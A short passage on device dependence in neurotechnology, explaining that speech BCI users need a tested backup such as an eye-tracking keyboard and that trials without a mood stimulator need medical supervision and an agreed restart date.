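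The same test would be wrong for someone whose device replaces a lost ability. A speech BCI user who cannot speak without the device is not too dependent on it, but does need a tested backup, such as an eye-tracking keyboard kept charged and within reach in case the implant fails. Turning off a patient's mood stimulator could bring back the illness, so a doctor should supervise any trial without it, with a date agreed beforehand for turning it back on.
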